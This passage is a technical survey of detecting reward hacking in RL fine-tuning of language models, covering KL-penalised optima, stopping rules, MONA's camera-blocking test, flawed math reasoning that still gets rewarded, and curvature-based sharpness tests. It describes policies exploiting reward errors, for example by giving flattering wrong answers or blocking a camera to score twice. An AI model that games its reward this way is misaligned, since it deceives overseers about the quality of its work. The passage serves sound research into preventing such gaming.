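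The spread of rewards for each prompt is therefore worth recording alongside the gradient. If the spread is near zero and the reward is below its known maximum, the run has stalled. A learned reward usually has no known maximum, which makes a stall harder to recognise. (The gradient norm also serves as a rough measure of sharpness, a use discussed below.)

### Stationarity and the error in the reward

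Suppose that all these problems are absent and the gradient really is zero at a maximum of the learned reward. Write e for the error in the reward, the learned reward minus the true reward. The average learned reward of a policy is then

J_r(π) = J_R(π) + E_π[e].

If the gradient of J_r is zero, the gradient of J_R equals minus the gradient of E_π[e]. The true reward can still rise quickly in some direction if the average error falls at the same rate in that direction. Both gradients are zero only if the average error is also stationary at that point. An error that is the same for every output does no harm, because its average is stationary everywhere. A KL penalty does not affect the argument, because it appears in both the learned and the true objective and cancels.

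*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a legal-reasoning model was trained on a reward for surface features, with no penalty for failing to commit to an answer. The best policy under such a reward never commits. After training, answers to 84 held-out questions scored close to a ceiling of 0.99, and almost all were wrong. The paper describes the policy as having "optimised correctly for the wrong objective". Even before training, higher-scoring answers were slightly less likely to be correct, so checking the untrained model's answers could have given an early hint of the problem.

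In a science run from *Rubric Dropout*, the training reward averaged 94.8% over the last 200 of 600 steps, while the gold score, measured on different prompts, averaged 50.4%, down from a peak of 67.5%. A developer who waits for the learned reward to level off may therefore stop too late, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns.

### The exact optimum under a KL penalty

Training on the penalised objective, E_π[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀), should converge to the exact solution given earlier, with probabilities proportional to π₀ · exp(r/τ). Most papers write β for the penalty weight τ. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the full four-step derivation.

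1. Write the KL divergence as an average over the policy's outputs and take out a factor of τ. The objective becomes τ · E_π[r/τ − log(π/π₀)].
2. Combine the two terms into one logarithm, giving τ · E_π[log(π₀ · exp(r/τ)/π)].
3. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) over all outputs y, and define the policy π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)/Z. The objective is now τ · E_π[log(Z · π*/π)].
4. Separate the constant, which leaves τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*).

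A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The maximum is therefore τ log Z, and only π* reaches it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets π* as the result of updating a prior, π₀, on evidence from the reward. The formula for π* is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory.

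Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: one vague, one correct, and one flattering but wrong. The reward model scores the first two correctly but scores the flattering one 6 too high.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering | 0.01 | −2 | 4 |

For τ = 1, the formula gives weights of 0.60, 0.39 · e = 1.060 and 0.01 · e⁴ = 0.546. Dividing by their sum, Z = 2.206, gives probabilities of 0.272, 0.481 and 0.247. The same calculation for other penalties gives the following policies.

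| Policy | Vague | Correct | Flattering | Learned reward | True reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0 |
| τ = 4 | 0.532 | 0.444 | 0.024 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| τ = 2 | 0.456 | 0.488 | 0.056 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| τ = 1 | 0.272 | 0.481 | 0.247 | 1.47 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.087 | 0.895 | 3.67 | −1.70 | 3.83 |

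All four trained policies have converged. Their gradients are exactly zero, so their reward, entropy and KL divergence would stay constant if training continued. Yet two of the four are worse than the reference policy. The true reward peaks at just under 0.40 when τ is about 3.3, but that value of τ can't be identified from the learned rewards.

At τ = 1, moving one percentage point of probability from the flattering response to the correct one lowers the average learned reward by 0.03 and the KL penalty by about 0.03, so the learned objective stays level, as it should at an optimum. The true reward rises by 0.03, so an objective that used it instead of the learned reward would rise by about 0.06, the same amount by which the average error falls. This policy is also an artefact by the definition given earlier, because another policy at the same distance from the reference gives the correct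 response about 94% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.94.

Step 4 of the derivation provides a strict convergence check. A policy's objective is below the maximum by exactly τ times the policy's KL divergence from π*, an identity that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls a standard fact. A developer could estimate Z by averaging exp(r/τ) over samples from the reference policy, then compare τ log Z, the maximum, with the objective reached in training. The estimate depends heavily on rare outputs with high scores. For τ = 0.5 the maximum is 1.75, but a hundred reference samples have a 37% chance of missing the flattering response, and the estimated maximum would then be about 0.63.

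A second check avoids estimating Z. At the optimum, log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/τ minus a constant for the prompt. If a developer plots this log ratio against the learned reward for several answers to one prompt, the points should lie on a line with slope 1/τ. Points on the line show that the policy is optimal for the learned reward and the penalty combined, and large deviations show that training has not converged. All four trained policies in the table would pass this check.

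### Stopping before convergence

When the learned reward contains errors, optimisation may pass the best policy well before it reaches that reward's optimum, as in the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a rule for when to stop optimising in environments with a finite number of states and actions.

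A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's average reward, so each reward function defines a direction in which reward rises fastest. The attainable occupancy measures form a flat-sided solid. Inside it, an optimiser can move straight in the learned reward's direction, and the true reward also rises if the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow it. The learned reward then rises more slowly, and the true reward may fall.

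The rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the learned and true rewards. At each step, the developer divides the gain in learned reward by the distance moved, and stops training when this ratio first drops below sin θ times its value for a move straight in the direction of the learned reward. The ratio falls as the path turns away from that direction by an angle α. Once α + θ exceeds 90°, further training would decrease at least one reward function consistent with the bound. Karwowski and colleagues proved that this stopping point gives the highest worst-case true reward, as long as the ratio declines along the path.

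An example with three responses shows how the rule works. Their learned rewards are again 0, 1 and 4, but they start with equal probabilities. In a single-step task, the occupancy measure is the list of probabilities. The steepest path leads to (0, 0.2, 0.8), gaining 2.94 per unit of distance, and then along an edge to (0, 0, 1), gaining 2.12. The ratio of these rates is 0.72, so the rule stops at the turn if θ is greater than 46°. If the true rewards are 0, 5 and 4, the angle is 57°, and the true reward is 3.0 at the start, 4.2 at the turn and 4.0 at the end. Stopping at the turn therefore gives a true reward 0.2 higher than continuing to the end. But if the learned reward is exactly right and the developer can only guarantee that the angle is at most 57°, the rule still stops at the turn, where the true reward is 3.4, although 4.0 was available.

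Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every fall, but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. In the other cases there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the reward or leave it unchanged. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule when avoiding a fall matters more than performance.

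One suggestion is to estimate the bound θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the rule may allow as much harm as training without it, and if it is too high, the rule can forbid useful training. For the vague, correct and flattering responses, the angle is 147°, so an accurate bound rules out any training, even though the policy with τ = 4 was slightly better than the reference. The angle gives all responses equal weight, while the KL penalty keeps the flattering response rare because it was rare to begin with.

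The bound is even harder to satisfy when the output space is large. With 10,000 responses whose learned rewards have a standard deviation of 1, moving in the direction of the learned reward raises that reward by 100 per unit of distance. Near the end of training, shifting probability from one response to another that scores 3 points higher raises it by only 2.1 per unit. That step would satisfy the rule only if θ were below about 1.2°. A language model has far more than 10,000 possible responses, so its limit on θ would be even lower.

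A commenter on the Alignment Forum summary of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* objected that the serious failures are the extremal ones, where the learned reward breaks down completely, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. The theorem covers such breakdowns if θ is large enough. The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of θ, because a developer would have to know how wrong the reward is in places the data do not cover. Another commenter doubted that reinforcement learning on language models follows anything like the steepest path. According to Karwowski and colleagues, a different path can make the rule stop at a worse point, but cannot cause the fall that the rule is meant to prevent.

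Other stopping methods use evidence other than the angle. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when a detector signalled reward hacking. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy won more comparisons than policies trained to the end, with or without a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run after several consecutive declines on a separate evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint. It ended 1.5% of healthy runs early, but this figure comes from a simulation whose hacking runs followed the curves of Gao and colleagues, and real runs may decline less regularly. The method also depends on the separate evaluation being sound.

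### Policies that have not converged

Stopping early also makes it harder to show that a reward is safe to optimise, because a policy that has not yet exploited an error may do so with more training. For example, an optimiser heading for the τ = 0.5 policy could pass through the τ = 4 policy, where the flattering response has a probability of only 2.4%. A reviewer reading 40 outputs sampled at that point would have a 38% chance of never seeing it.

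*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives a practical example using MONA, a training method intended to prevent multi-step reward hacking. The agent optimises over a short horizon, and an overseer who looks further ahead scores its actions. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, the agent should put a ball in a box in view of a camera, but it can block the camera and score twice. Heath replaced the original method's perfect overseer with classifiers trained on examples.

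| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary reinforcement learning and the perfect overseer come from the original project's released data, from runs of about a million steps. Heath's own runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Heath warns that the absence of hacking may partly reflect under-optimisation, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Blocking the camera and scoring twice also takes more steps than scoring once, so a weak agent would probably learn it later.

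Longer runs would help but might not settle the matter completely. Heath raises the possibility that the learned overseer's signal is too weak to train any coherent behaviour, in which case the policy could converge and still be incompetent. Zero hacking would be much better evidence if the agent also did the intended task nearly every time, as it did with the perfect overseer.

### Progress that leaves a flaw in place

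Convergence curves can also hide a fault that stays a constant share of the rewarded outputs. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the reasoning behind correct answers was sound. Accuracy rose steadily during training, but about 30% of the rewarded solutions continued to rely on guesses, skipped steps or other unreliable reasoning.

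The gain in accuracy was real. If accuracy had risen from 40% to 70%, for instance, the share of solutions that were correct and soundly reasoned would have risen from 28% to 49%. The share rewarded despite flawed reasoning would also have risen, from 12% to 21%, but the reward curve shows only the sum of the two shares.

Ding and colleagues then treated flawed solutions as failures during training. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, improved more slowly at first but ended higher. Ding and colleagues conclude that flawed solutions help a weak model find correct answers early on but hold it back later. The 30% figure depends on the single model that judged the reasoning, though they checked some of Qwen3-32B's cases by hand. They found that several other judges were too critical, objecting to trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

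### Where convergence checks are useful

A convergence check helps most when fresh judgements show that a policy performs poorly. If the policy has clearly not converged, its low true reward may come from insufficient training, and more exploration, a short supervised phase or more steps may help. If it has converged, the same optimiser will not improve it without a change to the reward or the penalty. Checking first avoids wasting labels on correcting the reward of a stalled run, or computing power on training a converged artefact for longer.

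Comparisons between reward models also need a convergence check. If a policy trained on a repaired reward model exploits it less than the old policy exploited the original, the repair may have worked, or the new run may have converged less. This is one reason to train for longer on a repaired reward model before trusting it. Comparing runs at similar convergence and similar KL divergence removes the most obvious form of this confusion.

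Curvature tests require convergence because second derivatives describe the shape of a peak only where the gradient is close to zero. On a slope, a small enough step uphill raises the learned reward, whatever the second derivatives are.

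## What the Hessian at an optimum measures

Once a run has converged, the Hessian, the matrix of the objective's second derivatives, describes how quickly the objective falls as the policy moves a small distance from its stopping point. It can help confirm that training has reached a maximum. Some researchers also use it to look for reward hacking, because they expect artefacts to sit on sharper peaks than genuine optima. Testing that idea requires knowing what the Hessian depends on. Under a KL penalty, it depends on the reward much less than one might expect.

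### Second-order conditions

If the gradient at θ is zero, a small change v in the parameters changes the objective J by about ½ · vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian. The eigenvalues of H give the curvature along perpendicular directions. If all of them are negative, θ is a strict local maximum. If any is positive, a small step in the corresponding direction raises J, so training has not reached a maximum. A point with both positive and negative eigenvalues is a saddle.

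A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian doesn't determine whether the point is a maximum along that direction. The functions −x⁴, x³ and 0 all have zero first and second derivatives at x = 0, but the first has a maximum there, the second increases through that point, and the third is flat. Large networks have many flat directions because many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs.

The sign of the curvature can distinguish a stalled run from a finished one. For the two-answer policy described earlier, whose gradient is equally small at both extremes, the second derivative in the steepest direction is 2p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). It is +0.002 at p = 0.001, where the run has stalled, and −0.002 at p = 0.999, where it has finished.

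Saddles in a penalised run come from the way the network parameterises the policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the penalised objective is strictly concave in the policy's probabilities, so it has a single maximum and no saddles. The network computes those probabilities as a nonlinear function of its weights, which can add saddles and further local maxima.

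### Three Hessians

Papers on reward hacking discuss the curvature of three different functions, and "flat" has a different meaning for each.

| Function | Variables | What high curvature means |
|---|---|---|
| Expected learned reward | Policy's parameters | Small changes to the policy's weights lower its average score |
| Learned reward | Output | Slightly altered outputs score much lower |
| Reward model's training loss | Reward model's weights | The comparisons determine those weights closely |

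In the one-dimensional example, the learned reward's second derivative with respect to the output is about −4 at the genuine peak, −500 at the narrow false peak and −2.2 at the broad one. Randomness in the policy's outputs can hide much of this difference. Suppose the policy draws its outputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, and training adjusts only the mean. The second derivative of the expected learned reward is then −2.9 with the mean at 3 and −3.8 with the mean at the narrow false peak. Most outputs miss the narrow peak, so the average score there is only 0.98, too low for training to favour that peak.

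The reward model's training loss can be flat with respect to a weight that controls a sharp peak in the learned reward. If one weight sets the height of the narrow peak, a comparison between outputs from 0 to 7 adds less than 10⁻⁴⁴ to the loss's second derivative in that weight, so data containing only such comparisons leave the height undetermined. A single comparison of 8 with 3 adds about 0.2. Laplace approximations use the Hessian of this loss with respect to the weights to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

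The reward has no second derivative with respect to a text output, because no continuous path leads from one answer to another. Images can be changed by small amounts. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) approximates the lowest reward within a distance ρ of an image by taking one step of length ρ against the reward's gradient. The method flattens the reward separately over images and over parameters, and the paper reports that combining the two worked best.

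### Estimating curvature in a large network

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes the whole matrix. Its product with a chosen vector v costs only about two gradients:

Hv ≈ (∇J(θ + εv) − ∇J(θ))/ε, for a small ε.

Automatic differentiation can compute the same product without the approximation. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) use this difference, with v set to the gradient, to penalise large gradients during training.

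The Lanczos method finds extreme eigenvalues from such products. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, removes the part that lies along earlier vectors, and repeats. After k rounds, this produces a k × k matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues approximate those of H. The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, is easier to estimate. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, vᵀHv equals the trace on average.

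Random perturbations can be used to estimate curvature without computing second derivatives. Adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter lowers the objective at a maximum by about ½σ² times the trace of −H. This average drop is called low-pass-filter flatness. Worst-case sharpness is the largest drop within a distance ρ, about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of −H. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method for finding flat regions, approximates the worst case by taking a gradient step that lowers the objective. Near an optimum, the true gradient is close to zero, so the direction of that step is mostly sampling noise.

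Noise is a wider problem because developers can only estimate expected reward from samples. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and a developer estimates a second derivative from the average reward at θ and at points 0.1 to either side. With N independent answers at each of the three points, the standard error is about 245/√N. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 600 million answers per point. Steps of 1 would need only 60,000, but would average the curvature over a much wider region. Using the same random numbers at all three points also reduces the noise.

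Differentiating the policy's probabilities gives another estimate, which needs no perturbed policies. If s is the gradient of an answer's log-probability and A its advantage (its reward minus the average), the Hessian of expected reward is

E[A · ssᵀ] + E[A · ∇² log π].

Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) use the same two-part split in *Flat-RLVR* to analyse how SAM changes a language model's updates. They argue that the second part roughly cancels because the advantages in a group of answers sum to zero. The first part still averages large terms of opposite sign, which makes estimates from small samples unreliable.

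### Measured reward surfaces

In *Cliff Diving* (2022), Sullivan, Terry and colleagues plotted the average return around trained PPO policies in 27 standard environments. For each environment, they chose two random directions in parameter space, scaled them to match the size of the network's weights, and evaluated a grid of policies perturbed along those directions. A typical grid had 31 × 31 points with 200,000 environment steps at each, or 192 million steps in total.

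Even so, the noise was sometimes large. The standard error averaged 0.2% of the return in Pendulum, a simple control task, but 22% in the Atari game Breakout and 65% in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Easy environments tended to have broad, smooth peaks, while those with rare rewards had large plateaus or noisy spikes.

Random directions can miss the steepest drops. If the Hessian of a model with a million parameters has one eigenvalue of −100 and the rest are zero, the average curvature along a random direction is only −0.0001. Sullivan and colleagues therefore also followed the estimated gradient at checkpoints throughout training. In almost every environment, they sometimes found cliffs, where the return held steady or rose briefly and then fell sharply.

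To check whether the cliffs affected training, they compared 12 checkpoints near cliffs with 12 others. In one setting, a few updates with A2C, an older algorithm without PPO's limit on update size, lowered the return by 7.0% near cliffs and raised it by 4.4% elsewhere. PPO's return changed by 0.2% or less in both cases. The rewards were the benchmarks' own scores, so errors in a learned reward cannot explain the cliffs. The peak also became sharper or lower, and often both, as networks went from 2 to 16 layers in three environments.

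Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measured curvature numerically in three simulated locomotion tasks. They report the curvature of the loss, which is the negative of the reward, so larger values mean sharper reward peaks.

| Task | Largest eigenvalue, PPO | Largest eigenvalue, PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,193 | 276 |
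| Walker2d | 7,240 | 272 |
| Hopper | 131 | 81 |

SAM flattened the peak in every task. But ordinary PPO on Hopper was flatter than PPO with SAM on either of the other tasks, so a flatness threshold chosen on one task would not work on another. Multiplying every reward by 10 would also multiply every eigenvalue by 10.

Measurements on language models are newer and smaller. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct final answers and no KL penalty. They measured how much random noise in the weights raised the training loss on a fixed batch of 32 prompts with six answers each. The loss rose by 0.4434 after standard training and by 0.0598 after training with SAM, a sevenfold difference in flatness. Average true reward hardly differed, with single-attempt accuracy over five benchmarks averaging 15.6% after standard training and 15.2% after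 SAM. With 256 attempts per problem, the standard model solved 64.8% of problems and the SAM model 67.3%, though the confidence intervals overlap. SAM may have changed the variety of the answers.

### Curvature under a KL penalty

As derived earlier, the penalised objective equals τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is its optimum. The Hessian at that optimum follows in three steps.

1. The first term is constant, so the Hessian of the objective is −τ times the Hessian of KL(π ‖ π*).
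2. Differentiating the divergence twice gives the sum over outputs of ∇²π · log(π/π*), plus the matrix F = E[ssᵀ], where s is again the gradient of log π.
3. If the network can represent π* exactly and training has reached it, log(π/π*) is zero for every output, and only F remains.

The Hessian is therefore −τF, where F is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the policy's output distribution changes as its parameters change. Given the network, its parameters and τ, the reward affects F only through the final policy. A developer could estimate the trace of τF by sampling answers and averaging τ‖s‖², without computing their rewards.

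If the parameters are the policy's logits for the vague, correct and flattering responses (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities p), the trace of F is 1 − Σp². This is the probability that two independently sampled responses differ.

| Penalty | Reward used in training | Vague | Correct | Flattering | Trace of −H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | Learned | 0.018 | 0.087 | 0.895 | 0.095 |
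| τ = 0.5 | True | 0.172 | 0.828 | 0.00005 | 0.143 |
| τ = 1 | Learned | 0.272 | 0.481 | 0.247 | 0.634 |
| τ = 1 | True | 0.361 | 0.638 | 0.0008 | 0.462 |

The policy that exploits the reward model's error reaches a flatter optimum than the policy trained on the true reward when τ = 0.5, but a sharper one when τ = 1, even though the error is the same. This happens because the weaker penalty at τ = 0.5 lets the exploiting policy concentrate on one response, while the stronger penalty leaves it divided among three.

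The choice of summary matters as well. For τ = 0.5, the smaller of the two non-zero eigenvalues of −H is 0.013 at the exploiting optimum and 0.00004 at the other, so by this measure the exploiting optimum is sharper. (The third eigenvalue is always zero, because adding a constant to every logit changes nothing.)

In logits, then, more varied policies have a larger trace for a given τ. Work on whole networks has reported the opposite pattern. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an earlier finding that flat minima are associated with maximum-entropy solutions, and the flatter models of Kim and colleagues appeared to give more varied answers. These measurements involve different parameters and objectives, so the results are compatible, but they rule out a general rule linking flatness to variety.

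A real network may be unable to represent π*, or may stop short of it. The Hessian then keeps a second part, E[a(y) · ∇²π(y)/π(y)], where

a(y) = r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − τ log Z.

The quantity a(y) is the deviation from the straight line in the convergence check described earlier, so the reward contributes directly to the Hessian only to the extent that the policy isn't optimal for it. The better a run has converged, the less information its curvature adds about the reward beyond what can be learned from the policy.

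Without a penalty, the Hessian depends on the rewards, but it shrinks toward zero as training continues. For the two-answer policy, the curvature is −0.002 at p = 0.999 and −0.0002 at p = 0.9999. A longer run therefore looks flatter in these coordinates, whether or not the favoured answer deserves its score.

### The reparametrisation objection

Curvature also depends on the parameterisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that replacing θ by new parameters η, with θ = g(η), changes the Hessian at a stationary point from H to GᵀHG, where G is the matrix of first derivatives of g. If g and G are both invertible, the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues stay the same, so a maximum remains a maximum. Its sharpness, however, can take almost any value.

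Suppose a developer stores the flattering response's logit as three times a parameter. At τ = 0.5, the Hessian trace at the exploiting optimum rises from 0.095 to 0.470, while the trace at the other optimum stays at 0.143. Neither policy's response probabilities change, but the exploiting optimum is now the sharper of the two.

In common networks, such changes are possible without redefining the parameters. A rectified linear unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the weights before it by 0.1 and those after it by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but increases the second derivatives in the first set of weights by a factor of 100. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of the loss with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue and trace. They could not find a similar construction for one measure, the largest increase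 in loss within a randomly chosen subspace.

One solution is to scale the perturbations to the weights. Sullivan and colleagues did this for their plots, and *Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does it during training with adaptive SAM, whose result does not change when weights are rescaled. Scaling the perturbations accounts for rescaled weights but not for every other change of parameters.

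Another reply is to define nearby policies by their behaviour. *SHAPO* (2026) presents SAM as a method that works with any choice of neighbourhood, and *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses the policies within a given KL divergence. Reparameterising the model does not change that set. But for the full penalised objective, this measure cannot distinguish one optimum from another, because a policy at a divergence of δ from π* loses exactly τδ, whatever π* is. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the same relationship to justify comparing training methods by their penalised return.

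The result is different when only the reward is measured, without the penalty. Among policies within 0.01 nats of the exploiting optimum at τ = 0.5, the lowest average learned reward is about 0.15 below the optimum's. For the policy trained on the true reward, the corresponding drop in true reward is about 0.06. The exploiting optimum now looks less robust because the scores of its answers vary more, but they would vary just as much if the high scores were deserved.

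The third reply is empirical. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among networks trained in the usual ways, those that generalise well tend to be in flatter minima, but later work found this relationship less dependable. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found that flatness provably implies generalisation in some two-layer network settings, while in others some of the flattest models fail to generalise. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

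Even a dependable relationship between curvature and generalisation would not show whether an optimum is genuine. Generalisation here means performing as well on new data as on the training data, which for a policy, as Ackermann and colleagues note, would mean earning a similar learned reward on new prompts. A policy that exploits an artefact can easily do that if the reward model overrates the same kind of answer on every prompt.

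### Flat parameters and robust actions

Lee and Yoon connect flatness in a policy's parameters to robustness in its actions, and later arguments about reward hacking rely on this connection. They call a maximum flat with radius E if the expected return does not change under any parameter change of length up to E. They call a policy robust with radius Δ if its return does not change when every action shifts by up to Δ. Their proposition gives Δ ≤ ‖M‖ · E + O(E²), where M contains the derivatives of the policy's average action with respect to its parameters.

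The proof assumes that actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed covariance. Changing the parameters by a small ε then moves the average action by about Mε, which has the same effect as adding Mε to every sampled action. Since the parameter change does not affect the return, adding Mε to the actions does not affect it either.

This argument covers only the shifts that some small parameter change can produce. If M stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, then E = 0.1 guarantees robustness to shifts of 1 in the first direction but only 0.01 in the second. The formula gives 1, which overstates the robustness in the second direction. A parameter change also moves the actions in many states together, whereas real disturbances may differ from one step to the next.

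The experiments support the practical claim more convincingly than the proof does. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the actions reduced the HalfCheetah return from 4,758 to 1,469 for PPO and from 6,523 to 4,949 for PPO with SAM. But this robustness does not show that a high score is genuine. In the one-dimensional example, shifting the output by 0.5 lowers the learned reward by 0.27 at the broad false peak and by more than 0.4 at the genuine peak.

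Lee and Yoon also tested robustness to reward errors by adding random noise to the reward during training. The final return in HalfCheetah fell by 1,132 for PPO and by 540 with SAM. The noise averaged zero, so over many samples it favoured no particular behaviour, unlike a reward model that consistently overrates certain outputs.

Ackermann and colleagues allow a small drop in return instead of requiring it to be constant, but they keep the normal distribution and the distance between actions. They acknowledge that this distance is hard to define for language models and suggest measuring it in the model's internal representations, where answers with similar meanings may lie close together.

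## Whether artefacts sit on sharper peaks

Ackermann and colleagues need a way to measure the distance between outputs because their argument is about nearly identical answers with very different scores. People should value such answers about equally, so at least one of the scores is probably wrong. The sharpness hypothesis goes further and predicts that a policy exploiting such errors ends on a sharper peak than a policy that has become good.

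### An intuition about shortcuts

Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF, a modification of PPO, assumes an informal version of the hypothesis. Using one or two words more often rarely makes a text much better, so if such a small change sharply raises the learned reward, the policy has probably found an error in the reward model. During training, the method compares the policy's most probable next token with a randomly sampled one. It makes the most probable token less likely if its advantage is unusually large, and more likely if its advantage is slight.

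Its developer tested it on GPT-2 small with a deliberately faulty reward. A sentiment classifier scored each text between about −0.5 and 0.5, but any text containing the word "Nietzsche" earned 1.0. Ordinary PPO policies used the word in 85% of their texts, while policies trained with the modified method used it in 26%. When the developer rescored the texts without the bonus, the two groups' sentiment scores did not differ detectably.

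The developer tested for sharpness by moving the weights of ordinary PPO policies along the direction of greatest curvature. Some policies had been trained with a bonus for every mention of the word, and others without it. Very close to the stopping point, the curvature was similar in both groups. The groups differed only under larger changes, where the policies exploiting the bonus were on much taller peaks, and the difference was clearest when only the last layer's weights were moved. A Hessian test would have missed this because the Hessian describes only the immediate neighbourhood. The bonus also had no upper limit, and a larger reward makes a peak steeper even if its shape is the same.

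The hypothesis that artefacts sit on sharper peaks is weaker for tasks with many steps, because honest work can be fragile too. If the chance of failure at each step rises from 2% to 3%, the success rate of a five-step exploit falls from 90% to 86%. The success rate of a fifty-step honest solution falls from 36% to 22%, so by this measure the honest policy is on the sharper peak. A policy that can recover from its mistakes would also make an exploit less fragile, so the hypothesis may hold less well for more capable systems.

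### Sharpness in the one-dimensional example

The earlier example with outputs from 0 to 10 contains one artefact that a sharpness test catches and one that it misses.

| Peak | Second derivative | Largest drop within 0.3 | Largest drop within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, at 3 | −4 | 0.18 | 1.57 |
| Narrow false peak, at 8 | −500 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| Broad false peak, at 8 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

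Suppose a developer rejects any policy whose learned reward drops by more than 1 when its output changes by up to 0.3. This rule rejects the narrow false peak but accepts both the genuine peak and the broad false one. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the broad false peak is flatter than the genuine peak, so any threshold that rejects the broad false peak also rejects the genuine one. Dividing each drop by the height of its peak leaves the order unchanged.

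Ranking the peaks by the lowest score within 0.3 of each gives the same result. The narrow false peak then scores 0.06, the genuine peak 3.82 and the broad false peak 4.90. A developer who optimised this flattened reward would avoid the narrow false peak but choose the broad one.

A peak's width here is the distance from its top at which it has lost 39% of its height. The narrow false peak has a width of 0.1, the genuine peak 1.0 and the broad false peak 1.5. A false peak of height 5 is flatter at the top than the genuine one if its width exceeds 1.12. Best-of-n also finds broad false peaks sooner than narrow ones, so a sharpness test can miss the errors that optimisation reaches most easily.

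### How sharpness implies wrong scores

Ackermann and colleagues make the intuition precise. Two answers to the same prompt form a sharp pair if they are at most δ apart but their learned rewards differ by more than K. If the true reward is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the true rewards of a sharp pair differ by at most Lδ. The learned reward must therefore be wrong about the pair if K is greater than Lδ.

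The proof converts this error into a lower bound on the excess Bradley–Terry loss, which is the learned reward's average loss minus the true reward's average loss on the same pairs.

1. For a given pair, let p be the true probability that an annotator prefers the first answer, and q the probability that the learned reward predicts. The excess loss on that pair is the KL divergence between a coin with probability p and a coin with probability q.
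2. On a sharp pair, p lies between 1 − σ(Lδ) and σ(Lδ), while q lies above σ(K) or below 1 − σ(K).
3. The two probabilities therefore differ by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ).
4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, puts the KL divergence at no less than 2(p − q)². Averaging over all pairs, and counting zero for pairs that are not sharp, gives

excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P,

where P is the probability that two answers drawn independently from the policy form a sharp pair.

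With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, p is at most 0.62, and the closest q can be to it is 0.88. If one pair in ten is sharp, Pinsker's inequality gives an excess loss of at least 0.013, and calculating the divergence directly raises that minimum to 0.022. For comparison, Gao and colleagues reduced their reward models' loss by about 0.03 when they increased the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 8,000.

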